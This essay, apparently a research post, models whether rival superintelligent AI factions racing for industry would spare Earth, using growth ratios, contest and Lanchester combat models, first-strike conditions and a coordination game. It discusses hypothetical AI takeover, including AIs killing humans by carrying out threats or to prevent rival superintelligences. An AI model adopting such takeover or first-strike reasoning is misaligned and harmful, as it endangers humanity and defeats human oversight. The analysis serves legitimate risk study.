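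Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a guaranteed share of resources might not help humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that an AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They expect its other preferences to distort this one. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI might edit people similarly. It might also grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Supporting ordinary human lives would take only a small share of the AI's resources, but so would each of these alternatives.

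## How a delay changes the balance between two rivals

If an AI with no rival starts a month late, it loses about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could reach. If it has a rival that doesn't wait, it may also lose part of its share to that rival. Christiano makes an exception for this case in his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, because a couple of days hardly affect the total but could give one competitor a much larger share. He thinks that AIs at war with each other might have to develop quickly, or take resources from humans, to win.

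### The lead ratio

Let A be a faction that ignores Earth and B one that spares it. They start equal and double equally fast, but sparing Earth sets B back by a time d. At any moment, B has the industry that A had a time d earlier. A has doubled d/T times since then, so

lead ratio = 2^(d/T).

The ratio stays the same as long as both factions keep growing at that pace. Suppose they then divide an unclaimed resource in proportion to their capacity. If R is the lead ratio, A gets R/(1 + R) of the resource and B gets 1/(1 + R). The table shows these shares for four delays (own calculations).

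| Delay in doublings | What might cause roughly this delay | Lead ratio | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Giving up Earth's mass, out of all the planets' mass | 1.002 | 50.05% | 49.95% |
| 0.1 | Sheltering eight billion people after six doublings | 1.07 | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| 1 | Giving up Earth's mass, out of the inner planets and the Moon | 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | Launching industry into space early | 8 | 88.9% | 11.1% |

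If the doubling time T is one year, a two-day delay is about 0.005 of a doubling. B's share falls from 50 percent to 49.9 percent, so B loses about one part in 530 of what it would have had. An AI with no rival would lose only one part in 900 billion of the reachable galaxies through the same delay. Having a rival therefore makes B's proportional loss more than a billion times as large, although the total hardly changes, because A gains what B loses (own calculations). This supports Christiano's contrast between society and a single competitor. But 50.1 percent is not "a much larger share" than 49.9 percent, so this difference alone is not enough to reach his conclusion.

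### Testing "a couple of days"

The same delay produces a larger lead when industry doubles faster. The table shows the lead ratio (own calculations) after a delay of two days and after a delay of a month, which is Christiano's rough guess for keeping Earth livable.

| Doubling time (T) | Lead ratio after two days | B's share after two days | Lead ratio after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.004 | 49.9% | 1.06 |
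| 1 month | 1.05 | 48.9% | 2 |
| 10 days | 1.15 | 46.5% | 8 |
| 2 days | 2 | 33.3% | about 38,000 |

A two-day delay leaves A twice as large as B only if industry doubles every two days. At Binder's central estimate of four to eight months, A's lead would be about 1 percent or less. Even if the whole economy could double every 16 days, like his fastest solar power system, the lead would be only 9 percent. At realistic doubling times, A could gain a much larger share from a couple of days only if a small lead can win a large prize, or if growth speeds up.

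Faster doubling doesn't make every delay more harmful. If sparing Earth takes away a fixed share s of B's industry, the delay is T × log₂(1/(1 − s)), and the lead ratio becomes

lead ratio = 1/(1 − s).

The relative size of the two rivals does not depend on the doubling time T. A faction that lost 3.3 percent of its industry, Earth's share of the planets' usable matter, would face a rival 3.4 percent larger whether T was a year or a month. Faster growth would therefore shorten the delay from sparing Earth, but it would not reduce the percentage by which B trailed its rival.

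A delay of fixed length does more harm when doubling is faster, as the last column of the table shows. For example, gathering people into shelters or flying the first machines to Mercury may take weeks or months, no matter how fast factories can copy themselves.

B could fall much further behind if moving into space early slows its growth. Suppose A doubles 6.6 more times on Earth before heat forces it to leave, while B grows half as fast in space and doubles only 3.3 times. A is then about ten times as large as B. If A's growth rate also halves once it moves into space, the ratio stays the same.

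The ratio is the same whether those doublings take years or weeks. With T at 4.6 days, this slowdown causes exactly the one-month delay that Christiano guessed. Because of that delay, an AI with no rival would lose a quarter of one galaxy on average, while an AI with a rival would end up with a tenth of the rival's industry. If each doubling in space took only 10 percent longer than on Earth, A would be about one and a half times as large as B (own calculations).

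### Differences in growth that last

A lasting difference in growth rates widens the ratio for as long as growth continues. If B's growth rate is lower than A's by a fraction ε, then after A has doubled n times,

lead ratio = 2^(εn).

If B grew 1 percent more slowly than A throughout the roughly 44 doublings from present energy use to the Sun's whole output, A would end up about 1.36 times as large as B. If B grew 10 percent more slowly, A would end up 21 times as large. To stay within 1 percent of A's size, B would have to match A's growth rate to about one part in 3,000 (own calculations).

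The difference is much larger in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which compares a country that reinvests everything with one that reinvests only half. Binder uses the example to show why people's wish to consume might not slow growth as much as standard economic models predict. Firms compete for market share, countries for power and individuals for position. When investment earns such high returns, those who invest more aggressively can overtake their rivals within a few years.

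A faction that spared Earth could reinvest far more than half its output. If it spent a constant 1 percent of its net output on protecting the planet, its growth rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.792 per year. A rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 0.80 would be 8 percent larger than the faction after ten years and twice as large after 87 (own calculation).

Supporting a fixed number of people does less harm, because the power they need becomes a smaller share of a growing industry. If B sheltered eight billion people from the sixth doubling onwards, the lead ratio would level off at about 1.07 (own calculation). The gap would keep widening only if the resources B gave people grew with the industry, as they would if B promised humans a fixed percentage of its output.

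The gap opens much faster if one side holds back. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, a researcher, considers whether the world might choose to double its economy every year instead of every month, to give people more time to deal with dangers. A country that did this alone would be in serious trouble. After one year, a rival that started at the same size and kept doubling monthly would be 2,048 times as large (own calculation). According to the introduction, a country that delays could, more generally, face rivals 10, 100 and then 1,000 times its size. At equal growth rates, those ratios correspond to delays of 3.3, 6.6 and 10 doublings.

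### Growth that speeds up

The ratios so far depend on each faction's doubling time staying constant. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative and tentative, examines what happens if growth accelerates. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and would remain so if both grew at the same constant rate.

AI could change this because it lets a country turn output into labour. More output buys more robots and computers, which produce more output, so growth may become faster as the economy becomes larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

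Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, Y(t) is its output after time t, and k is a constant. The growth rate in this equation is k × Y, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Output would become infinite at time 1/(kY₀), which can't happen, so the equation can describe growth only until some limit on technology or resources slows it.

The equation turns a fixed time lead into a widening ratio. Let τ be the time A has left before its output would become infinite. A's output is proportional to 1/τ. B follows the same curve a time d later, so it has τ + d left, and

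lead ratio = (τ + d)/τ = 1 + d/τ.

The delay d is constant while the doubling time τ shrinks, so the ratio rises. The table applies this to two factions, A and B, that start with 1,000 and 990 factories. A's first doubling takes a year, so its output would become infinite after two years. B stays about 7.4 days behind (own calculations).

| Time left for A (τ) | A's factories | B's factories | Lead ratio |
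|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (the start) | 1,000 | 990 | 1.01 |
| 6 months | 4,000 | 3,800 | 1.04 |
| 1 month | 24,000 | 19,300 | 1.24 |
| 1 week | 104,000 | 51,000 | 2.1 |
| 1 day | 730,000 | 87,000 | 8.4 |

With a constant doubling time, A's lead would stay at 1 percent, but under this equation it becomes more than twofold in fewer than seven doublings. Larger starting gaps have extreme results. For example, by the time the US economy became infinite, Britain's would have grown by only 14 percent (own calculation).

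Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of how quickly robot makers learn implies a milder acceleration. If the doubling time T starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, a month's delay gives a ratio of 1.06 at first, 1.26 once T has fallen to three months, and about 2.5 after 12 doublings, when T is a little over three weeks. The ratio stops growing when T stops falling. If the fastest possible doubling time were a week, the ratio would settle at about 20 (own calculations, assuming that each faction learns only from its own production).

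AI research could accelerate in a similar way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a case in which more capable AI makes research more productive while computing power also grows. In the model, an index of AI capability takes about 15 months to reach its halfway point and about three more to reach the top, where AI surpasses the best human experts in every scientific field. A rival on the same path but three months behind would be only halfway up the index when the leader reached the top (own inference).

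### Trade between the leader's rivals

B falls further behind in these examples because each faction's growth depends only on its own size. This is less true when factions trade. Davidson points out that countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of each member. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it.

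A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the US could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the US about 70 percent. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

Among AI factions, B's delay might therefore not matter much if B could trade with others. Suppose A has 40 percent of all industry, and B and a third faction have 30 percent each. B and the third faction would grow faster as a bloc than A would alone (own example).

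Breaking off trade would also hurt the leader at first, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half the world's output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year or even every week, it would soon recover. It could also separate from the others gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms. This reasoning is less convincing if one side depends on a part it can't learn to make, because that side would then stop growing.

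A winning bloc might itself split. If 51 of 100 equal members left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join the first split. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a binding commitment could reassure them, and that a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

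### Copying the leader's technology

One objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that countries behind the technological frontier can copy the leader's discoveries. China and Japan grew much faster than the US for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. Rivals can take a robot apart or learn from published results, and even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model gave others clues about how to build a similar one. Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Companies that wanted to sell abroad would resist that effort. A single AI faction would face less resistance because it has no competing companies within it.

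If technology spread instantly, A and B would have the same growth rate at every moment, even if that rate kept rising. The ratio between them would then stay constant, as it does in ordinary exponential growth (own reasoning).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, explains the effect with an analogy in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, and a soft takeoff is an AI transformation like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.) Two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. Rivals that keep all their discoveries secret behave like this. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public sources, it is as if a strong wind supplied most of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance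 between them then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

Kokotajlo wrote the review to correct his earlier argument. He had reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for world domination during the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if progress became 10 to 100 times as fast. He still thinks so, but he had overlooked how hard it would be to keep such a lead. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the leader stays the same number of ideas ahead, a three-year lead shrinks to less than four months (own calculation). Kokotajlo also quotes Christiano, who agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated.

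In a later exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead in AI, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. If progress were 100 times as fast as usual, those six months would equal 50 years of ordinary military development. He expected copying to be too slow to help other countries, because human engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete.

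Davidson replied that the leader's competitors would have capable AI too, which should speed up copying about as much as it speeds up invention. He also thought that companies with rare expertise could hold out for a large share of the profits. For example, ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, might prefer to wait six months and deal with the leader's competitor. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligence could hack ASML, buy it, or pay its suppliers to work for the leader.

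Much of their disagreement concerns a superintelligent AI facing people or weaker AIs. Kokotajlo accepted that if both sides had superintelligent AI, copying technology might speed up almost as much as progress overall. Two rival superintelligent factions are closer to that case, so a technological lead might not last long unless they were very good at keeping secrets.

Experience with present-day AI also suggests that technological leads are hard to keep. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the US has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, but this has not produced a lasting gap in capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that present security can't stop determined states from stealing a trained AI model, so a competitor with enough skill can catch up by theft. RAND, a US policy research organisation, contrasts the view that AI eventually spreads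 to everyone with the view that it might let a leader entrench its position permanently. But the examples of copying come from a world of human companies, which publish results and sell their products to strangers, and AI factions at war would do much less of both.

Copying also can't undo every delay, because B can steal the design of a better factory but still has to build the factory. If sparing Earth left B with a tenth less industry than A, B could use A's designs to grow as fast as A, but it would remain a tenth smaller.

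### When growth reaches its limits

Limits to growth can close the gap between two rivals or make it permanent. Davidson notes that once a leader's technology can't improve any further, others will catch up. If A and B each owned half of the Solar System, B would fill its half somewhat later than A, but they would end up equal. If A instead used its temporary lead to claim more of the Solar System, B could never catch up by growing, because it would run out of room.

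How much A could claim depends on how the two sides divide new resources. Davidson cautiously assumes that each side takes them in proportion to its economy, so a country with 60 percent of world output gets 60 percent of space. On that assumption, claiming space preserves a lead without increasing it, and a two-day delay at a T of one year still leaves B with 49.9 percent. But he thinks it plausible, though uncertain, that whoever moves first could take much more than its proportional share. In that case, A could get the much larger share that Christiano has in mind.

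In a race to other stars, even a short delay might decide the outcome. If A and B launch equally fast probes from the same place, A launches two days earlier, and the first to arrive keeps each star, A gets every star. But B could reverse the result with slightly faster probes, and the farther the destination, the smaller the speed advantage B needs. At half the speed of light, a probe takes about eight and a half years to reach Proxima Centauri, so B's would have to travel about 0.06 percent faster to make up two days. The trip to the Andromeda galaxy takes 5 million years at that speed, and an extra 16 centimetres per second would be enough (own calculations, ignoring acceleration and assuming that the galaxy keeps its present distance).

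## When a small lead decides a conflict

A two-day lead can decide a race to another star because whoever arrives first keeps the star. In a war, however, faction A, which ignores Earth, may have slightly more industry than faction B, which spares it, and still lose because of a bad plan or an unlucky failure. Christiano's argument that a couple of days could matter therefore needs a rule that converts a lead in industry into a probability of winning.

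### Contest success functions

Economists use such a rule to study contests in which each side spends resources to win a prize, including wars, lawsuits and patent races. The commonest version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who wrote about firms and lobbies competing for government favours. If a and b are the resources of the two sides,

A's chance of winning = a^m/(a^m + b^m).

The exponent m measures how strongly an advantage decides the outcome. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, treats it as a measure of noise. When m is close to 0, the contest is almost a coin toss, and as m grows without limit, the larger side always wins. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) notes that the formula can give either each side's chance of taking everything or the share it takes. Dividing unclaimed resources in proportion to capacity is the case where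 m is 1.

The table shows A's chance of winning at four lead ratios (own calculations).

| Lead ratio | What might cause it | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.004 | A two-day delay when T is one year | 50.1% | 50.4% | 52% |
| 1.07 | Sheltering eight billion people after six doublings | 51.7% | 56.7% | 79% |
| 2 | A delay of one doubling | 66.7% | 94.1% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | Growing at half the pace in space while A doubles 6.6 times on Earth | 90.9% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

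A delay of d gives a lead ratio of 2^(d/T), so the odds that A wins are 2^(md/T). A delay of one doubling time when m is 4 therefore does as much harm as a delay of four doubling times when m is 1. When the two sides are nearly equal, A's chance of winning is about 17 × m × d/T percentage points above 50 percent. If T is one year, a two-day delay would give A a 75 percent chance only if m were about 275 (own calculations).

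Estimates of m from real battles are far lower. When researchers fit the formula to 315 European battles of the seventeenth century, m is about 0.7. For 188 battles of the Second World War it is about 3.4, although those records compare estimates of combat power instead of numbers of soldiers. At either value, a lead ratio of 1.004 adds less than half a percentage point to A's chance of winning. A lead ratio of 2 raises that chance to 62 percent at the lower value and 91 percent at the higher (own calculations). The true values could be higher, since Jia and colleagues warn that morale, intelligence and logistics are hard for historians to measure and that errors in measuring them distort the estimates. A war also consists of many battles, so a small advantage has more chances to affect the outcome.

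Hirshleifer thinks that Tullock's formula suits a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. Where there are refuges, poor information or tired victors, he prefers a formula based on the difference between the two sides:

A's chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−k(a − b))).

Here k corresponds to m. A side that commits nothing can still keep some of the prize, because the victor has to find and collect it. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a side that commits nothing against an opponent's 66 units keeps about 7 percent of the prize.

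Under this formula, a constant lead ratio would also become decisive through growth alone. With k at 0.01, a side with 1,004 units has a 51 percent chance of beating a side with 1,000. Once both have grown a hundredfold, the gap is 400 units and the chance is 98 percent (own example). That assumes k stays the same, which seems unlikely, because a gap of 400 units should matter less among 100,000 than among 1,000.

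### Lanchester's square law

A model of battle from the First World War makes small leads look much more important. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published it in 1916, and Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, restate it. Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units firing at it:

da/dt = −βb and db/dt = −αa.

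Here α is the rate at which one of A's units destroys B's units, and β is the rate at which one of B's units destroys A's. Under these equations, αa² − βb² stays constant throughout the battle, so A wins if αa² is larger than βb² at the start. The size of each force is squared because a larger force delivers more fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

If both sides have equally good weapons, the side with more units always wins, however small its lead, and it ends with

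survivors = √(a² − b²).

A force of 2,000 that meets 1,000 wins with 1,732 left. A force of 1,004 that meets 1,000 also wins, but only about 90 of its units survive (own calculations). Hirshleifer observes that this amounts to Tullock's formula with m infinitely large, since the chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1 where the forces are equal.

Such a victory would set A back much further than sparing Earth sets B back. If the fighting forces stand for all of A's industry, A falls from 1,004 units to 90 and loses three and a half doublings, or three and a half years when T is one year. A's lead before the war was worth two days of growth (own calculation). A third faction that started at the same size as A and stayed out of the fighting would then be about 11 times as large as A. A might therefore choose not to fight, even if its two-day lead made victory certain.

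### Chance, quality and defence

Lanchester's equations do not include chance. Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, study a version in which units fall one at a time, and the stronger side is more likely, but not certain, to inflict each loss. With equal weapons, 12 units beat 10 only about 77 percent of the time.

Luck matters less in larger battles because many small accidents cancel out. For a lead ratio of 1.004, Kearney and Martin's approximation gives the larger side these chances of winning (own calculations).

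| Units on the smaller side | Larger side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% |

Under this model, even a two-day delay would be decisive if a superintelligent faction fielded millions of machines. But losses in the model are independent of each other. Liang and Zhong list sources of uncertainty such as weather, errors of judgement, equipment failure and faulty intelligence, and several of these can affect a whole army at once. A faction that ran the same software in every machine could lose them all to a single flaw, and fielding more machines would not reduce that risk (own reasoning).

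The battle records support this doubt. For forces of about 20,000, close to the average in the seventeenth-century data, Kearney and Martin's model behaves like Tullock's formula with m at about 280 (own calculation), while the records give an m of 0.7. Poor measurement is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so most of the luck in real battles probably comes from events that affect a whole side.

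Small differences in quality can also cancel a small lead in numbers. Under the square law, B offsets A's lead of 0.4 percent if B's units are each 0.8 percent more effective. To offset a twofold lead, they would have to be four times as effective (own calculations). Two factions that designed their weapons separately would probably differ by much more than 0.8 percent, so a two-day delay would rarely decide the outcome.

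In records of battles since 1600, the attacker's chance of success is about 45 percentage points higher with better leadership and about 14 points higher with surprise. It is only about 5 points higher when the ratio of forces rises by one, for example from 2:1 to 3:1. Historians judged leadership after they knew who had won, which probably exaggerates its effect, but the ratio of forces is still only one cause among several.

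A side defending its own position usually has an advantage. According to an old military rule, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Critics object that the rule defines strength vaguely and rests on little evidence, and Liang and Zhong find that it holds only for some combinations of relative effectiveness and tolerance for losses. If the rule were correct, A would have to be 1.6 doublings ahead before it could attack B, or about 19 months when T is one year (own calculation). At that T, a month's delay would not leave B open to attack, but growing at half the pace in space would, because A would become ten times as large as B.

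### What records of battles say about the law

Researchers have tested the square law many times, with poor results. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on historical battles, counts nine tests on its data sets in *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016). Outsiders ran eight of them without the institute's knowledge. None of the nine established the square law. They did not really establish Lanchester's linear law either, which covers duels and unaimed fire and makes strength proportional to numbers instead of to their square.

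Most of the detailed work concerns two Second World War battles for which daily figures exist, Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944 and 1945. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) uses data from the whole campaign, including air sorties, and finds that neither law fits. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) finds that none of the basic laws fits particularly well or consistently does better than the others.

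*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews earlier results for Kursk. In one analysis, which counted only the troops fighting on each day, the square law accounted for 29 percent of the variation in losses and the linear law for 62 percent. When the same researchers divided the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawals, every law accounted for about 80 percent. Using the average losses in each phase, without using troop numbers, did equally well.

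Pincombe and colleagues also found that on days when the Soviet force was larger relative to the German one, Soviet losses were relatively higher, the opposite of what the square law predicts. This may be because commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. For most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used was unrelated to how many soldiers they had, so the number of soldiers was a poor guide to the amount of fire.

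These records concern human armies on land, with hills, trenches and tired troops. Machines fighting in open space might come closer to Hirshleifer's ideal conditions, and m could then be well above 4, but asteroids and moons would offer plenty of refuges. There is no direct evidence for the value of m in such a war, and the land records, the only evidence available, give no reason to expect a lead of 0.4 percent to decide it.

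### How often a delay would be decisive

Suppose now that whichever faction reaches some goal first takes everything. B's delay then changes the result only if B would otherwise have won by less than the delay. A 30-day delay doesn't change who wins if B would have been 40 days ahead, or if it would have lost anyway.

The chance of a decisive delay therefore depends on how close the race is likely to be. Let B's lead without the delay vary around zero according to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ days. The chance that a delay of d days turns a win for B into a loss is

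P = Φ(d/σ) − 1/2,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below x standard deviations above its average. For a delay much shorter than σ, P is about 0.4 × d/σ. The table gives the result for three values of σ (own calculations). The last row is the delay for a faction that makes 6.6 doublings in space at half the pace, with T at one year.

| Delay | σ = 1 day | σ = 30 days | σ = 1 year |
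|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 92 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 0.25 in a billion |
| 1 day | 34% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 50% | 34% | 3.3% |
| 6.6 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No delay can change the result more than half the time, because B would have lost the other half anyway. With σ at 30 days, the delay from giving up Earth's sunlight almost never changes the result, a one-day delay changes it in about one contest in 75, and a one-month delay changes it in about one in three.

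The 30-day spread is an assumption, because nobody has observed rival superintelligent factions. A different spread changes the answer greatly, as the table shows. Kokotajlo considered technological leads of 0.3 to 3 years, which would suggest a σ closer to a year, but factions that copied each other's discoveries might stay within days of each other.

The result also depends on the assumption that the average lead is zero. If B expected to be 30 days ahead, with the same spread, the chance that a one-day delay would be decisive would fall from 1.3 to 0.8 percent. If B expected to be 60 days behind, the chance would be only 0.2 percent. A delay matters more to each faction when there are more rivals, because the best of several competitors is likely to be close behind the winner. Against a single equal rival, a one-day delay lowers B's chance of coming first from 50 percent to 48.7. Against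 nine equal rivals, with the same 30-day spread between any two factions, it lowers the chance from 10 percent to about 9.3, which is more than twice as large a proportional loss (own calculations).

Even these small chances may be too much for a faction that cares only faintly about people. Suppose B would give up a billionth of everything it could hope to own to spare Earth. With σ at 30 days, a one-day delay carries a 1.3 percent chance of losing everything, an expected loss 13 million times what B would accept. A delay of 0.02 seconds carries a risk of three in a billion, which is also slightly too much (own calculations). The argument that faint concern would be enough to save humanity depends on the expected loss being tiny. In a winner-take-all race, it is tiny only if the delay is shorter than about a hundredth of a second or the race is unlikely to be close.

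B could avoid much of this risk by choosing when to make the sacrifice. It may know whether it has won before it has to leave a gap for sunlight, but it would have to limit the heat on Earth's surface while the contest was still undecided.

### First claims and first strikes

Claims to scarce sites are the clearest case in which timing counts for more than size. Jia and colleagues note that economists use the winner-take-all limit of Tullock's formula to model patent races, where the firm that falls just short gets nothing. A race for the only suitable launch site on a small moon could work the same way. If A arrived two days before an almost equally strong B, and defence favoured the occupier three to one, B would need three times A's strength to remove it. An advantage in defence protects B from a slightly larger rival, but it also helps A keep the sites it claimed first.

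This depends on the site being scarce. If two factions took a year to claim many equally good sites at the same pace, a two-day start would give A only about 50.1 percent of them (own calculation). Most asteroids are probably equally good sites in this sense. Mercury is more valuable, but it is large, so a faction that landed first might hold only the ground around its first factories.

A first strike can also outweigh a lead in size. Suppose that the side which attacks first destroys a fraction q of the other's forces before they can respond, and that the rest of the war follows the square law. The smaller side wins by striking first if

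q > 1 − 1/R,

where R is the lead ratio. At a ratio of 1.004, destroying 0.4 percent of the larger force is enough. At a ratio of 2 the strike must destroy half of it, and at a ratio of 10 it must destroy 90 percent (own calculations). Between near equals, then, the order of attack matters far more than a two-day difference in growth. A faction that expected to fall steadily further behind would also have a reason to attack early, while a small strike could still make up the gap.

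Growth affects a first strike mainly by determining when each side can launch one. If B gains this ability two days after A, A has two days in which it can attack and B can't. This helps A only if its weapons arrive within those two days. The Apollo spacecraft took about three days to reach the Moon, and flights between planets take months, so B would have its own weapons ready before A's arrived. An attack on computer networks could travel at the speed of light and cross the inner Solar System in minutes. Even then, a lead of 0.02 seconds would be useless against any target more than 6,000 km away, which is less than half of Earth's diameter (own calculations).

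A first strike is also less attractive if enough of the victim's forces survive to retaliate. A faction whose factories are all on Earth is easier to disarm than one whose factories are spread over several planets and asteroids. By moving into space early, B would grow more slowly but become harder to destroy (own reasoning). This might partly make up for the delay if B's space industry could make its own chips and didn't depend on supplies from Earth.

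### Short conflicts and long rivalries

How much this matters depends on how long the rivalry lasts. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects conflicts to be short, assuming that a single AI can easily gain a decisive strategic advantage.

A few days of ordinary growth can't produce an advantage of that kind. Under Tullock's formula, A must be 99 times as large as B to have a 99 percent chance of victory if m is 1, and about three times as large if m is 4. Those ratios correspond to leads of 6.6 and 1.7 doublings (own calculations), or 6.6 and 1.7 years if T stays at one year. For Soares to be right, one AI must start far ahead of the others, grow at an accelerating pace, or win by something other than size, such as taking over its rivals' computers. A superintelligence might well manage this against humans or much weaker AIs, but it is less obvious that it could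 against a rival of similar ability.

Contests between near equals can also end without a winner. Jia and colleagues describe a version of Tullock's formula in which a side wins only if it outperforms the other by some margin:

A's chance of winning = a^m/(a^m + c × b^m).

The number c is greater than 1 and is higher when a side needs a larger margin to force a win. With c at 3, two equal sides each win a quarter of their contests and draw the other half. If A is twice as large as B and m is 4, A wins 84 percent of the time, B wins 2 percent, and 14 percent are draws (own calculations). Strong defences would raise c and so make long rivalries more likely.

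If Soares is right about short conflicts, B's restraint towards Earth would seldom affect who wins, because the war would end before heat forced B to slow its growth. The winner would then have no rival, and would give up only a minute share of the reachable galaxies by sparing Earth. Whether it spared Earth would depend on its goals. Soares thinks it would also have a motive to kill humans before they built another superintelligence. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive, so the winner would not have to kill anyone for its own safety.

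A short conflict could still be deadly, since nearly all industry, and therefore the fighting, would be on Earth. Christiano thinks weak AI systems in particular might kill many people during a takeover, for example by making threats to force humans to back down and then carrying them out. Killing most humans might also be the easiest way for such a system to win. These deaths would not depend on industrial doubling times.

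The delay from sparing Earth matters more in a long rivalry, unless the factions agree to stop competing. The waste-heat limit is probably seven to nine doublings away, or seven to nine years if T is one year and less than a year if T is one month. If a war ends before then, waste heat need not force any faction to choose between keeping pace and keeping Earth habitable. If the rivalry lasts longer, a faction that grows half as fast in space ends up with a tenth of its rival's industry, and its chance of winning falls to about 9 percent even with m as low as 1.

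## Whether rivals could agree to leave Earth alone

B can fall far behind A by sparing Earth, but only if A doesn't spare it too. The lead ratio depends on the difference between their delays, so it doesn't change if both lose the same amount of time. If industry doubles every month and two equal factions each lose a year, each is then 1/4,096 of the size it would otherwise have been, but they are still equal (own calculation). They lose only what an AI with no rival would lose, which is a few of the most distant galaxies.

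### A game between two factions

Suppose A and B start equal and each now chooses whether to spare Earth. They later divide unclaimed resources worth 100 points in proportion to their industrial capacity. Each also values Earth's survival at 0.1 points, a thousandth of the value of those resources. Earth survives only if both spare it, since one faction's waste heat is enough to ruin the planet. The table shows the results for two delays, leaving out the lost galaxies (own calculations).

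| Choices | Delay of 0.003 doublings | Delay of 3 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Both spare Earth | 50.10 each | 50.10 each |
| A uses Earth, B spares it | A 50.05, B 49.95 | A 88.9, B 11.1 |
| A spares Earth, B uses it | A 49.95, B 50.05 | A 11.1, B 88.9 |
| Both use Earth | 50 each | 50 each |

With the shorter delay, which is about a day if T is one year, mutual restraint is stable, because if B spares Earth, A gets 50.10 by sparing it too and 50.05 by using it. Mutual use is also stable, because a faction that spares Earth alone loses a little and saves nobody. A does better by sparing Earth if it is at least 52 percent confident that B will too (own calculation).

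With a delay of three doublings, A and B each do better by using Earth, whatever the other does. Both end up with 50 points, although each would get 50.10 if both left Earth alone. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Restraint would be stable without enforcement only if each side valued Earth at 38.9 points or more.

Very faint concern is not enough to prevent defection, even in the first game. For a short delay of n doublings, a lone defector increases its share by a fraction of about 0.35 × n, or one part in 960 when n is 0.003. A faction willing to give up only a billionth of its resources would defect for even a millionth of that gain. But it would reliably leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, because closing it would raise the faction's share by less than a quarter of a billionth (own calculations).

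### Greenblatt's two conditions

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt limits his exception for industrial races to cases where both the AIs can't coordinate and any AI that tried to keep humans alive would have to use a substantial fraction of its resources to do so.

Whether the condition about resources holds depends on how B saves people. If B shelters eight billion people after six doublings, it loses about 3 percent of the share it would have had. If B moves its growth into space early and grows half as fast there, it loses more than 80 percent (own calculations). Preserving Earth's surface could therefore meet the condition, but sheltering people probably doesn't. However, "substantial" seems too high a threshold, since even a 3 percent loss would be far too much for a faction that cared only slightly about people.

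Supporting people may barely slow a faction in the first few years. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder's model of the shift to a fast-growing economy keeps human consumption at its present level. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, electricity generation still doubles in 2.4 years. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up growth, because machinery makers can't expand fast enough to use the extra investment. Reinvesting only half lengthens the first doubling to 2.6 years. The model doesn't cover an AI that stops supplying people and takes over the factories that served them.

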